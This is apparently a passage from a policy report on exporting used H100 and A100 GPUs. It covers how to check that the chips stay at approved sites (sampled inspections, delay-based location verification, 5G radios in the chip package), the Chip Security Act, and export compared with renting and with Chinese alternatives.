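| The seller makes a buy-back offer at an independent valuation | Gives the operator a safe way to sell | None, if the operator may refuse |
| The operator records and destroys failed GPUs locally | Stops salvage and false reports of failure | Lost income from spare parts |
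| After a serious breach, the seller may stop support and claim a penalty, once an independent arbitrator has confirmed it | Gives the terms force without letting either government decide alone | The risk of losing support, and legal fees |

The $6 million is the rent on 257 H100s at $2.74 an hour each, so the real cost would be lower if other customers wanted to rent the chips. An operator that also hopes to buy new Nvidia chips may have to accept a complete ban on Chinese tenants anyway.

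If the partner will accept only some of these terms, the seller should insist on the customer checks, the audits and the control over resale. The data hall with stricter security can be added later, when someone wants to run a closed model. A buyer that refuses all outside audits should not get 10,000 H100s, even if it agrees to everything else, because nobody could tell whether it was keeping its other promises.

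## Checking that the chips stay where they were sent

If 1% of the 10,000 H100s went missing, a random check of 300 GPUs would have a 95% chance of revealing it. If half went missing, checking five would almost certainly be enough. It would be harder to get into the building at short notice and make sure that the chips on show are real. Network checks could replace many visits, and the H100 has the hardware for them, but they would need new firmware and trusted servers nearby.

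*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares methods that regulators could start using within about a year. It discusses exported chips in general. The table adds management software, a proposed radio check, and what each method would mean for used A100s and H100s.

| Method | What it proves | Who runs it | Cost | Works with used chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
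| Serial-number register | Which chips should be at the site | Seller at first, ideally a central body later | Low | Both |
| Shipping and customs records | The paperwork agrees about where the chips went | Exporter, auditor or BIS | Staff time | Both |
| Photographs, video and seals | Something that looks right was there | Auditor or BIS, with the operator's help | Less than a visit | Both |
| Site inspection | The sampled chips were there that day | Auditor or BIS | Travel and several days' work | Both |
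| Return request | The sampled chips were close enough to arrive in time | BIS, at an embassy or consulate | Secure storage, shipping and downtime | Both |
| Management software | What the operator's system reports | Operator or Nvidia | Low | Both for inventory, newer chips first for location |
| Delay-based location verification | How far the chip can be from a known server | Chip maker or a trusted third party | $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a worldwide network | H100 with new firmware, A100 only in a weaker form |
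| 5G radio in the chip package | The chip is near an approved base station | Regulator and a phone company | Unknown | Neither |

### Serial numbers and shipping papers

Every other method depends on knowing which chips should be at the site. The American cloud company can list each GPU's serial number, server and rack before unplugging anything.

BIS has no central register for the list. Its licence and export records show how many chips a company has received over time, but not how many are on a site today. Avellar and Grunewald note that ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, although BIS requires data centres approved as validated end users to keep them and report twice a year.

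CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends making one body responsible for knowing every chip's intended location, even after several changes of owner. This would help most with used chips, because Nvidia and the server makers have little reason to keep tracking a chip that has been resold several times. They are generally not liable for what a later owner does unless they knew about it.

An auditor can check a shipment by picking some serial numbers and following them through the licence, invoice, carrier tracking, bill of lading and warehouse receipt. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that language models could do much of this reading, but they rate the method's effectiveness as low because companies can forge documents or hide behind complicated ownership. It should catch careless exporters more often than organised smugglers.

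Paperwork is weakest while the chips are in transit. OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* relays a 2025 report that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in selected shipments under investigation. The seller of 1,250 servers could openly put trackers in its crates, as exporters of other expensive goods do. A tracker shows only where the crate went, so someone still has to open it on arrival and check the serial numbers.

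### Photographs, video and seals

A numbered seal on a crate or rack shows whether anyone has opened it since the last check. Seals cost very little, but a technician has to break them for every repair, so they are useful only if the operator records each repair and fits a new seal.

Photographs with a time and location attached are also cheap, but they are easy to fake. Live video is better because the auditor can give unexpected instructions, such as asking staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack. Avellar and Grunewald recommend using cameras that cryptographically sign their footage and placing each in view of another, so that tampering with one is visible on the other. Even with these measures, they rate video as only moderately effective, because software can now generate a convincing live feed.

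CSET judged that video is not secure enough to rely on. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), a researcher on the CSET report explained that a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Of the five categories CSET considered, only physical inspections and one kind of network check met all four criteria. Video is still useful between inspections, because an operator's refusal to open a rack on camera would be a good reason to send an inspector.

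### Inspecting a sample of the GPUs

An inspector does not need to see all 10,000 GPUs. If the inspector chooses serial numbers at random from the seller's list, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is approximately:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share missing)ⁿ

where n is the number of GPUs checked. With 1% missing and 300 checked, that is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%.

| GPUs checked | 1% missing | 5% missing | 10% missing | 50% missing |
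|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% | 97% |
| 30 | 26% | 79% | 96% | Over 99% |
| 60 | 45% | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 300 | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 450 | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The number of checks needed barely depends on the size of the fleet. Finding a 1% loss among 100,000 GPUs would also take about 300 checks. A front company that had sent on most of its chips would fail within the first few checks, so the largest losses, which matter most, are the easiest to find.

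Smugglers usually move whole eight-GPU servers, so an inspector is much more likely to find a loss by drawing GPUs individually than by checking every GPU in a few servers. If 1% of the servers have gone, checking all 304 GPUs in 38 servers has only about a one-in-three chance of finding the loss. Drawing 300 GPUs individually works much better because it takes the inspector to about 270 different servers. At an assumed ten minutes per server, that is 45 hours of work, or about three days for two people. A check of 60 GPUs would take them less than a day.

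These figures hold only if the inspector never mistakes a fake for a real chip. The replica servers in the Supermicro case allegedly carried manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. If half the fakes got past the inspector, the sample needed to detect a 1% loss would rise from 300 to about 600.

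Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the identity of the people showing them round and to check that the equipment works. A stronger test, which works for the H100, is to have a running chip sign a message with its own cryptographic key. The A100 has no equivalent that an outsider can trust to the same degree, so the inspector could run a short calculation on the server to see whether the server performs like eight A100s.

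Repairs will produce false alarms. At the failure rates Meta reported, up to 9% of the fleet would fail in a year. Avellar and Grunewald cite a much lower rate for chips that needed replacing, about 0.45% a year across 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre. Both figures can be right because a restart clears many faults. At the lower rate, the operator would replace about 45 of its 10,000 GPUs a year, and a sample of 300 would include one or two of them. The operator should therefore record every swap. If it reports 500 dead chips in its first year, far more than the expected 45, inspectors should visit.

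### Who would do the inspecting

BIS does not have enough people to visit sites often. Suppose the six officers it had for East, South and South-East Asia in 2025 were responsible for 50 shipments like this one, and two officers visited each site twice a year, spending three days there and two more on travel and reports. That would take 1,000 officer-days a year, or about three-quarters of the six officers' working time, leaving about a quarter for new chips, machine tools and everything else under export control.

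More money would help BIS, and the administration has requested $450 million for the agency in the 2027 financial year, but Avellar and Grunewald do not expect that to close the gap. CSET's *Export Controls* page points to a Bloomberg report on staff shortages and licensing delays at BIS.

Private auditors could do most of the routine work. BIS would have to accredit them, which it does not do now, and make sure that they don't depend on the operator for repeat business. At an assumed $2,000 per auditor per day, three days' work by two people would cost $12,000 plus travel, which is small compared with the shipment's cost of around $200 million.

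Whether inspectors give notice of a visit may matter more than how many chips they check. With two weeks' warning, an operator could borrow servers to replace diverted ones or bring the diverted ones back. An unannounced check of 60 GPUs is probably more useful than a scheduled check of 300, but the operator and the host government have to agree in advance to let inspectors in without notice.

### Asking for chips back

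Inspectors can also have chips sent to them. Under a proposal that Avellar and Grunewald describe, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would check the chips and return them. An owner in Jakarta whose chip was in Shenzhen would struggle to deliver it in time.

Avellar and Grunewald rate mail-in inspections as highly effective, whereas CSET excludes them as insufficiently secure. They seem to disagree mainly about whether the embassy staff inspecting the chips could recognise a counterfeit or relabelled one, which would take training and equipment that most embassies do not have.

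Avellar and Grunewald also say that requests would add little to the replacement work data centres already do, but that depends on the sample size. Requesting 30 chips twice a year would give a 96% chance each time of revealing a 10% loss. It would also require the operator to remove 60 chips a year, more than the 45 or so it would otherwise replace, and to take a server offline each time. Looking for a 1% loss would require BIS to have 300 H100s shipped, worth about $6 million. Return requests make more sense as an occasional test for large losses, or for a site that inspectors can't easily reach.

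### Management software

Data centres already use software that lists each GPU's serial number, temperature, power use and workload. It works on both the A100 and the H100, and the operator can send the list to an auditor every day at almost no cost. However, the operator controls the computer that produces the list, so the auditor has to trust the operator not to falsify it.

Nvidia announced its own fleet-management software in December 2025. Customers choose whether to install it, and an agent on their servers reports the GPUs' condition to Nvidia. The company has confirmed it is also developing a location check based on how long the chips take to communicate with Nvidia's servers. That feature was due to appear first on Blackwell chips. Reuters reported at the time that Nvidia was considering options for the A100 and H100 generations, so used chips from those generations may not have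 it.

As Rajaraman and colleagues point out, an operator can disable or remove Nvidia's agent. A contract could make this much less of a problem by requiring all 10,000 GPUs to keep reporting. If 200 stopped reporting for a week, the auditor would know which ones to ask about. The operator might have a good explanation, such as a failed cooling pump, which the auditor could inspect.

### Measuring distance by delay

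Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a message takes 1 ms to reach a chip and come back, it has covered at most 200 km, so the chip is within 100 km of the server that sent the message. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the maximum distance.

In delay-based location verification, a trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private cryptographic key stored inside it and returns the result. The server checks the signature and how long the reply took. The signature is needed because any computer near the landmark could otherwise answer on behalf of a chip in China. The number is random so that nobody can prepare the chip's reply in advance.

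Suppose the landmark is in Jakarta and the H100s are 30 km away. Over a perfect fibre, the reply would take 0.3 ms. In practice it might take 6 ms, because cables are not straight, routers add delay and the chip needs time to sign the reply. A 6 ms reply shows only that the chip is within 600 km of the landmark. That is much farther than the true distance, but it is enough to rule out China. Shenzhen is about 3,300 km from Jakarta, so a reply from there would take at least 33 ms by fibre. Several landmarks can narrow the area further, because the chip must be within the calculated distance of each one.

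Network delay can therefore make an honest chip look further away than it is, but it cannot bring a distant chip inside a circle based on the speed of light. (Radio signals through air are about 50% faster than light in fibre, so a strict verifier would allow 150 km per millisecond.)

If chips at their approved sites sometimes take 40 ms to reply because the local network is congested, the verifier must accept 40 ms or raise constant false alarms. With a 40 ms limit, a chip in Shenzhen with a fast private connection could also reply in time. Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could manipulate delays in both directions, and that anyone who took over a landmark could falsify its measurements. They recommend placing many landmarks near high-risk countries and registering each chip at a specific site.

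The method also has limits that better networks won't remove. It cannot tell Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru just across the water, and it doesn't show who owns or rents the chip. It works only once the chip is installed and online, so a server stolen from the port won't respond. It should still be accurate enough to check that a chip is in the right country. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the 2024 proposal on which much of the later work builds, describes it as less precise than GPS but much harder to fake.

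### Whether used chips could support it

The H100 could probably support delay-based verification after a firmware update. Engineers have demonstrated a basic version on H100s, and the chip has a secure enclave, an isolated area that holds its identity key and can sign messages. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by how ready they are. Software-based location checks and chip registers are in its near-term group, meaning they need engineering but no fundamental research, while physical inspections can start now.

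The A100 lacks such an enclave. *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says CSET considered signing the replies in hardware, firmware or ordinary software. Hardware is the most secure option but cannot be added to chips already in use. Software is the cheapest and least secure. CSET recommends firmware as the compromise, which suits the H100. The A100 would probably have to use software, which an operator with full control of the server could interfere with.

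The identity key is the weak point even in newer chips, because a well-equipped owner may be able to extract it. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel instead propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in how it behaves. They re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small-scale tests, but nobody knows how well this would work on 10,000 chips that age and overheat.

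The technical costs look manageable. Avellar and Grunewald put firmware development at under $1 million and a landmark network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the basis for the network estimate as 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. One shipment would not need the whole network, and five landmarks near the data centre would cost about $125,000 a year, or $12.50 per GPU.

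CSET compared network checks with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar. This strongly supports using network checks in a system that tracks chips worldwide. It matters less to the seller of one shipment, who can hire auditors next month but can't write the Nvidia firmware that network checks need. CSET still wants a small number of inspections to follow up suspicious results.

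If Nvidia released the firmware for H100s, an American seller could install it and record every chip's key while the servers were still in its own building.

For A100s, the electricity meter may be a useful substitute. A full site of 10,000 H100s draws about 13.7 megawatts, and the auditor could do the same calculation for A100s. With half the H100s missing, the site could not draw much more than 7 megawatts, but a 1% loss would lower the reading by only 0.14 megawatts, which normal changes in demand would hide. Satellite images are even less sensitive. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a detection limit of around 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, so 1,000 diverted chips could sit unnoticed in an ordinary building.

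### A radio inside the chip

5G CATS, a design by Rajaraman and colleagues, would check a chip's location over a private 5G network instead of the public internet. The chipmaker would build a 5G radio, a cryptographic unit and a lock into the same package as the GPU. A phone company would run a base station at each approved data centre, and a verifier would regularly challenge the chip through it. Since the reply would not pass through the data centre operator's server, its timing would be steadier and harder to alter.

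In simulation, honest replies over ordinary 5G varied by 39.3 ms, enough to hide a fibre connection of about 3,900 km. A faster, more predictable type of 5G cut the variation to 2.6 ms, equivalent to about 260 km of fibre. The verifier then rejected every reply relayed from 300 km or more away, whereas with ordinary 5G it did so only from 2,000 km.

The chip would work only while it held a short-lived permit, which each successful check would renew. An earlier proposal would have permanently disabled a chip after one failed check. In a replay of the simulated data, that rule disabled 11 of 20 compliant chips, even with the faster radio. Temporary permits paused compliant chips for at most one round. The verifier would flag a chip only if it failed at least 9 of its last 1,000 checks.

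The results are promising for future chips, but they come from a simulated cell with one GPU and no other traffic. A real data centre would have thousands of chips and a lot of metal. The design also can't help with the example shipment, because nobody can add a radio inside an H100's package. If Nvidia adopted it in 2028, mid-life chips would start to have it around 2030.

### The Chip Security Act

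The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make some form of verification compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a version of it in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism on covered AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow, "to the maximum extent practicable", reliable checks on whether a chip had gone to a forbidden destination.

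The bill does not insist on network tracking. A 2025 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists four possibilities:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic certificates from an American-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the chips;
- location checks using a trusted landmark server;
- other mechanisms that the Commerce Department chooses.

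Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reports that the committee's version keeps this choice of mechanisms and leaves the decision to the Commerce Department. She says she has no legal training, but her main criticism is sound. A "periodic" inspection may be predictable, which would give the operator time to prepare. The department could fix this by requiring random dates.

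The bill would require a mechanism when someone next exported, re-exported or transferred a chip, so H100s already in India would not need one until then. The American company could ship its 10,000 GPUs without one before the requirement took effect, but the Indian operator might need one to sell them to another Indian company later. Used chips will change hands often, so the requirement would gradually apply to many of those already abroad. Some A100s could also become hard to resell unless the department accepted audits for them.

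Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act by early December 2026. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three chip measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Act was still one of the three under consideration in November. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the defence bill, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). His support makes passage more likely, but the final text could still change or drop the requirement.

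Industry and lawmakers also disagree about whether the technology is ready. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could track the chips. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. But the H100 demonstration and Nvidia's own development work make "infeasible" hard to defend for newer chips. "Untested" is fairer, since nobody has run such a system across many countries with smugglers trying to defeat it.

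BIS could act without the bill. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* notes that an earlier BIS authorisation required operators to be able to show that their chips had not left the destination country, and named delay-based verification as one way. BIS could put a similar condition on a licence for Saudi Arabia or Indonesia now, but not on a sale to India.

### Objections to tracking

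A partner government may not want an American company collecting data from the machines that run its public services. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, replies that a location check would reveal a chip's approximate region and nothing about its models or data, and that chip companies already collect far more intrusive information about their customers' hardware. This reply is convincing for a location check alone, but less so for management software, which can show how busy a ministry's servers are. The partner could reasonably accept the location check and refuse the rest, especially if an independent body ran the landmarks, as CSET recommends.

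A system that can locate a chip might later be used to disable it. Ansari thinks the main obstacle to remote disabling is political, because many states would not give anyone that much power over their infrastructure. The Center for AI Safety notes that the bill would not let the government require kill switches or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a set area. That answers the objection to this bill, but a partner that remembers Microsoft cutting off Nayara Energy may worry about a later bill. The contract could promise that a failed location check would lead only to an inspection, but not under the 5G design, because a chip that failed its checks would stop working.

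CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises the related risk that buyers will turn to suppliers whose chips come without American monitoring. Few buyers could get 10,000 comparable chips from China for now, but they might prefer to buy H100s from a foreign broker who asked for no tracking. This is another reason to apply the same rules to every seller.

The R Street Institute argues that giving the secure enclave a path to the network would expose the part of the chip that protects customers' data, and that attackers could overload the landmark servers or interfere with their measurements. This is the most serious technical objection. H100s can already send signed identity reports through their host servers, so a location check need not give the enclave its own internet connection. But any new firmware could contain a mistake that would affect every chip that installed it, so outside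 researchers should test the update before it becomes compulsory. A flaw would do less harm to an operator running only open models than to one protecting a closed model's weights.

**Weak results for the money.** CSET prefers network checks to the alternatives but says they have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. Supporters mostly reply that the checks need not be perfect. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argues that a smuggler with a large data centre would have to fake the location of thousands of chips at once. *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, from AI Frontiers, adds that even an imperfect system could give BIS early leads, which would be useful because the agency otherwise has no reliable way to know where chips end up.

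Tracking seems worthwhile for large fleets, but its value for small ones is doubtful. Deceiving the system about 5,000 GPUs would take a lot of work and leave many chances for error, while a laboratory with one stolen server could avoid tracking by keeping it offline.

### Checks for the 10,000 H100s

The seller could run the following checks with today's technology:

- **Before shipping,** it lists every serial number, tests each server and records the signed identity of each GPU.
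- **During shipping,** it sends sealed crates with trackers, in batches. It holds back the next batch until someone has matched the previous one to the list.
- **Within a month of installation,** auditors check 300 GPUs chosen at random and have each one sign a message.
- **After that,** they check 60 GPUs twice a year without notice. Each visit has a 95% chance of finding a 5% loss and a 45% chance of finding a 1% loss.
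- **Between visits,** the operator sends a daily inventory and its power readings, and explains any GPU that stays silent for more than a week.

If one chip is missing without explanation, the auditors should sample another 300, and if several are, they should count every chip. If Nvidia releases location firmware for the H100, the operator should install it once independent researchers have tested it. The auditors could then concentrate on chips that fail to respond or respond too slowly.

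In Saudi Arabia or Indonesia, the auditors would report to BIS if the licence required it. In India, they would report to the seller, who should agree with the operator beforehand on when to tell BIS. The auditors would need to visit a shipment of A100s more often, because its inventory reports would be easier to falsify.

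## Comparing export with the other ways to give partners AI

A partner country that mainly wants AI services should usually rent them from American data centres before it buys 10,000 used H100s. Renting starts sooner, puts no chips within reach of smugglers overseas, and costs about the same per user if the partner pays only for the capacity it uses. Buying makes more sense for a government that insists on owning its hardware and already has the electricity to run it.

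### Five options for the same country

The table compares five ways to provide AI to the people the example shipment would serve. Costs are in dollars per user per year, first for the small open model in the earlier capacity estimates and then for the larger one.

| Option | Speed | Cost per user | Local control | US leverage | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used H100s sold to a local operator | Months if the site has power, years if not | $3.40 / $17 | High | Little after the sale | Depends on the buyer |
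| Used H100s run locally by a US company | Months if the site has power, years if not | $3.40–10 / $17–50 | Limited | High | Good |
| New GPUs sold to a local operator | As above, plus any wait for supply | $1.60 / $12 | High | Moderate, while the buyer wants more chips | Worth more to smugglers, but easier to track |
| Models or H100s rented from US data centres | Days | $4–10 / $20–50 | Low | High | Best |
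| Chinese chips or models | Days for models, uncertain for chips | Many models are free, chip prices are unclear | High | None | No American checks on users |

New GPUs are the cheapest option. When running the small model, about 220 new B300 servers could do the work of all 1,250 used H100 servers, assuming a B300 performs at least as well as a B200. They would cost around $110 million, compared with about $200 million for the used servers, and would need less than a quarter of the electricity. These figures spread the cost of the hardware over three years and leave out buildings and staff.

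At October's price of $2.74 an hour, renting 10,000 H100s around the clock would cost about $10 a year per user of the small model, nearly three times the cost of owning them. A partner that paid the same hourly price only for the capacity it used would spend about $4, because the earlier estimates assumed that people use only 40% of the fleet's capacity over a whole day. The hourly price also covers buildings and staff. American providers have a reason to charge only for the capacity used, because midday in Mumbai is the middle of the night in Virginia, when their own customers need fewer chips.

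The partner could also rent newer chips. EconoTimes put B200 rents at $9.52 an hour in late November. Even at that price, serving users of the small model would cost about 40% less on B200s than on H100s at October's rent.

A US company that runs its own H100s abroad will want to earn about as much as it could at home. The partner might therefore pay close to the full rental price, even though the hardware is old.

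Distance matters little for a chatbot, because a signal takes at least 130 milliseconds to travel from Mumbai to Virginia and back by fibre, while the answer takes several seconds to write. Data laws are a bigger obstacle to serving partners from abroad. The Institute for Progress (IFP) notes in its response to the Commerce Department's request for comments on AI exports that many governments restrict the movement of data across borders, which limits what a foreign data centre can do for them.

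For exported chips, when a site gets power matters much more than the price of that power. Leaving 10,000 H100s idle loses $20 million a month in rent, which is more than their electricity bill for a year. Halving the price of power from 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to 5 would save $7 million a year, or about 11 days' rent. A partner should therefore prefer a site that can start next month to one with cheaper electricity that must wait another year for a grid connection.

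More local control usually means less American leverage, because a US company can cut off a customer at a site it runs but not at one it has sold chips to. Selling new GPUs still leaves some leverage, because the buyer will probably want parts and the next generation of chips. On 30 November Nvidia also announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its fleet-tracking software, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Someone buying used H100s from an American cloud company may be able to avoid that requirement.

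The US government also seems to prefer American operators, at least for large deals. On 23 November it agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar by the end of 2028. Up to 200,000 of them are for data centres that US companies operate, and up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). The preliminary plan for the United Arab Emirates gave American companies a larger share, four-fifths.

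### The case for selling chips abroad

Supporters of chip exports want American hardware established in partner countries before Chinese hardware arrives. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, summarised the idea as "Winning the AI race = market share" (quoted in AI Frontiers). David Sacks, another adviser to the administration, says officials should ask whether every proposed control helps American technology dominate the world. He worries that much of the developing world could be running Chinese models on Huawei's chips in five years.

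In CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*, the trade lawyer Thomas Howell argues that export restrictions slow American chipmakers' research by cutting off foreign revenue. He says they also encourage other countries to design products without American technology, which are then not covered by US controls.

Revenue is a weak argument for exporting used chips. When a cloud company sells 10,000 old H100s, Nvidia gets none of the money, although the seller may spend it on new Nvidia chips. Market presence is a stronger argument. Engineers in Jakarta who learn to run AI services on H100s will know Nvidia's software, so their employer will find it easier to buy Nvidia chips again than to switch to Huawei.

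Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, compares AI to 5G mobile networks. He says countries bought telecoms equipment from Huawei because the United States had not put together packages that would let Western alternatives compete. The administration wants to avoid repeating that mistake, so its main export programme sells packages.

### The American AI Exports Program

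President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. It supports groups of companies that offer foreign buyers what officials call the "full stack" of AI, from hardware and data to models, security and applications. The International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department agency which runs it, says the programme aims to preserve American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from US adversaries.

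Companies submitted 78 applications to the American AI Exports Program, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). The Commerce Department named the first 33 groups on 16 November, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, with SI standing for "Super Intelligence". American diplomats will offer foreign governments a menu of the 33 packages. The companies behind the chosen packages will get faster export reviews, priority referrals for federal financing and help from US officials in negotiations.

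These results show which companies the department supports, but they indicate little about how much AI anyone abroad will use. IFP proposed better measures, including how long each data centre takes to start operating, how busy it is, and whether cloud customers renew their contracts. As a warning, it cites a one-gigawatt data centre that Microsoft and G42 planned in Kenya, which has reportedly stalled. A project of that size would need about 70 times as much power as the example shipment.

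The programme may also support deals that need no help. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urged the administration in June to stop the programme from becoming a way to approve what companies would do anyway. This criticism is more serious because the government's budget is small compared with private investment. IFP counts about $305 billion in authorised funding over six years at the two most likely lenders, or roughly $51 billion a year, which must also cover energy, transport and other projects. The largest American cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone, so federal loans will not change many of their decisions.

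A $200 million sale of used servers is small enough for a loan guarantee to matter, especially to a buyer in a country where borrowing is expensive. The sale would have been a poor fit for the first phase, which required a full stack. The second phase, due to open for applications on 30 November, lets companies apply for support on a single deal without offering every layer. A used-GPU seller could apply, but would have to explain why public money should help export chips that already rent for good prices in America.

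### Chips can run anyone's models

AI Frontiers rejects the 5G comparison because a country that buys Huawei's 5G equipment must also use Huawei's software, while an Nvidia GPU can run models from any developer. In 2024, Chinese developers trained 100 of 103 models on American hardware. Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most popular family of open models in September 2025, and many of its users were Western companies with American chips.

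Seven of the eight open-weight models in the earlier table of what fits on an H100 server come from Chinese developers, as does the "larger model" behind the cost estimates in this section. A local operator looking for the best free model that the used H100s in the example shipment can handle may well choose a Chinese one, and the United States would then have spread Chinese AI on American hardware.

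Dean Ball, the main staff author of the executive order, acknowledged in November 2025 that America could help pay for data centres abroad and then find the infrastructure "being used to run models from China or elsewhere". He proposes that American model developers, with government support, join the hardware suppliers and data-centre operators to provide the AI service as well. OpenAI already has such a scheme, OpenAI for Countries, which aims to build data centres abroad and offer versions of ChatGPT that suit local needs. But AI Frontiers found that most deals announced by late 2025 were plain hardware sales.

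AI Frontiers seems right about models, since a chip sale does nothing to keep DeepSeek's models out of a data centre. Its argument is less convincing for the layer between the chip and the model. Nvidia's software ties customers to Nvidia, so a chip sale can keep Huawei's hardware out for years.

If Washington mainly wants to deny customers to Huawei, exporting used H100s may help. If it mainly wants people abroad to use American models, the seller needs a model developer as a partner, or the partner country should rent access to American models directly. Requiring the buyer to run only American models would probably fail. A local operator could switch models in an afternoon, and many customers choose open models because they can adapt them and keep their data to themselves.

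Renting out access to chips in America or closely allied countries would also earn more than selling the chips, at least for H100s at October's rents. AI Frontiers argues that renting brings in continuing revenue, while a sale brings in a single payment. The American company would still own the chips.

### Whether Huawei would fill the gap

Sacks said in 2025 that China was already exporting Huawei chips with DeepSeek models to developing countries. AI Frontiers replied in December 2025 that Huawei was not yet exporting AI chips and was unlikely to start until it could meet demand at home. It cited an estimate of 805,000 Ascend chips (Huawei's AI processors) for 2025, far below what Chinese customers wanted. Production could fall in 2026 if Huawei could not import enough high-bandwidth memory, which US rules restrict.

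Howell repeats Sacks's prediction that Chinese chipmakers will soon meet domestic demand and compete with American companies around the world. Del Sozzo and colleagues, however, cite production estimates that show Huawei falling further behind Nvidia by 2027. China's continued interest in smuggled and second-hand Nvidia chips also suggests a shortage. Still, Huawei may have begun exporting chips since AI Frontiers described its exports a year ago.

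A shortage at home would not stop Huawei from winning a few contracts for political reasons. An order for 10,000 chips would have taken only 1.2% of its estimated 2025 output, and Beijing might accept that to gain a foothold in Indonesia. Fifty such orders would have taken 62%, which is hard to imagine while Chinese companies are short of chips. Huawei could therefore take a particular deal from Nvidia, but it could not replace Nvidia across the developing world.

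The quality of the chips is harder to compare. AI Frontiers says that Huawei's own roadmap includes no chip to match the H200 until late 2027 at the earliest, while Del Sozzo and colleagues rate the H200 only slightly above the Ascend 910C. They may be measuring different things, since a chip's peak arithmetic speed reveals little about its memory or software. For a buyer choosing between an Ascend and a used H100, reliability and software probably matter more than a small gap in rated speed, and AI Frontiers describes Huawei as weaker on both.

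IFP is more worried about small deals, in which Chinese companies could combine a modest number of chips with other infrastructure. This is a realistic risk in Indonesia, where Huawei helped build the telecoms networks. Nvidia halted server deliveries there in November, which gives Indonesian operators another reason to approach Huawei. Used H100s could replace those servers, but an American seller would still need a licence to supply a local operator.

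Chinese models are a much more immediate competitor than Chinese chips. Anyone can download the open models today, and factory capacity does not limit the number of copies. A ministry that used the developer's service would have to send data to China, but it can avoid this by running an open model on its own servers. It would still have to test the model for political censorship and hidden flaws.

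### What partner countries want

IFP judges that most countries want American technology but do not want to depend on America. It describes Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria as "swing states" with good reasons to keep both the United States and China as suppliers. Talk of American dominance is popular in Washington but may put them off.

Two disputes in India suggest that such a country might want to own its hardware and avoid old chips. Microsoft suspended Nayara Energy's services, which showed the risk of relying on a foreign provider, and the IndiaAI Mission drew complaints about its A100s. Selling used H100s outright would address the concern about foreign control but worsen the one about old chips.

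New GPUs sold outright would satisfy both, and exporters need no country licence to send them to India. Indian operators can therefore choose between used H100s and new B300s. At early-2026 prices, the B300s would be the better choice on cost. The H100s could be the better choice if Nvidia had no B300s to deliver, or if the American owner sold the H100s at a large discount. Kumar's argument that India is a good place to reuse old GPUs depends on their resale price as much as on India's hundreds of millions of users.

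Owning the chips also gives less independence than it seems to. An Indian operator would still rely on Nvidia for firmware and on Nvidia's suppliers for parts, and would need US permission to resell the chips in some countries. But if a supplier refuses the next order, the operator has time to adjust, whereas a cloud provider can stop a service the same day. That extra time may justify higher costs for a hospital or a tax office.

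To make American-run services more acceptable, IFP suggests that companies put the data centre in the partner's own country, use confidential computing, and give the partner tools to test American models itself. These measures would help with privacy and trust, but a US company could still obey an order from Washington to suspend the service. Nayara's experience supports that fear. A partner could reduce the risk by keeping a few hundred GPUs of its own for essential services and renting everything else.

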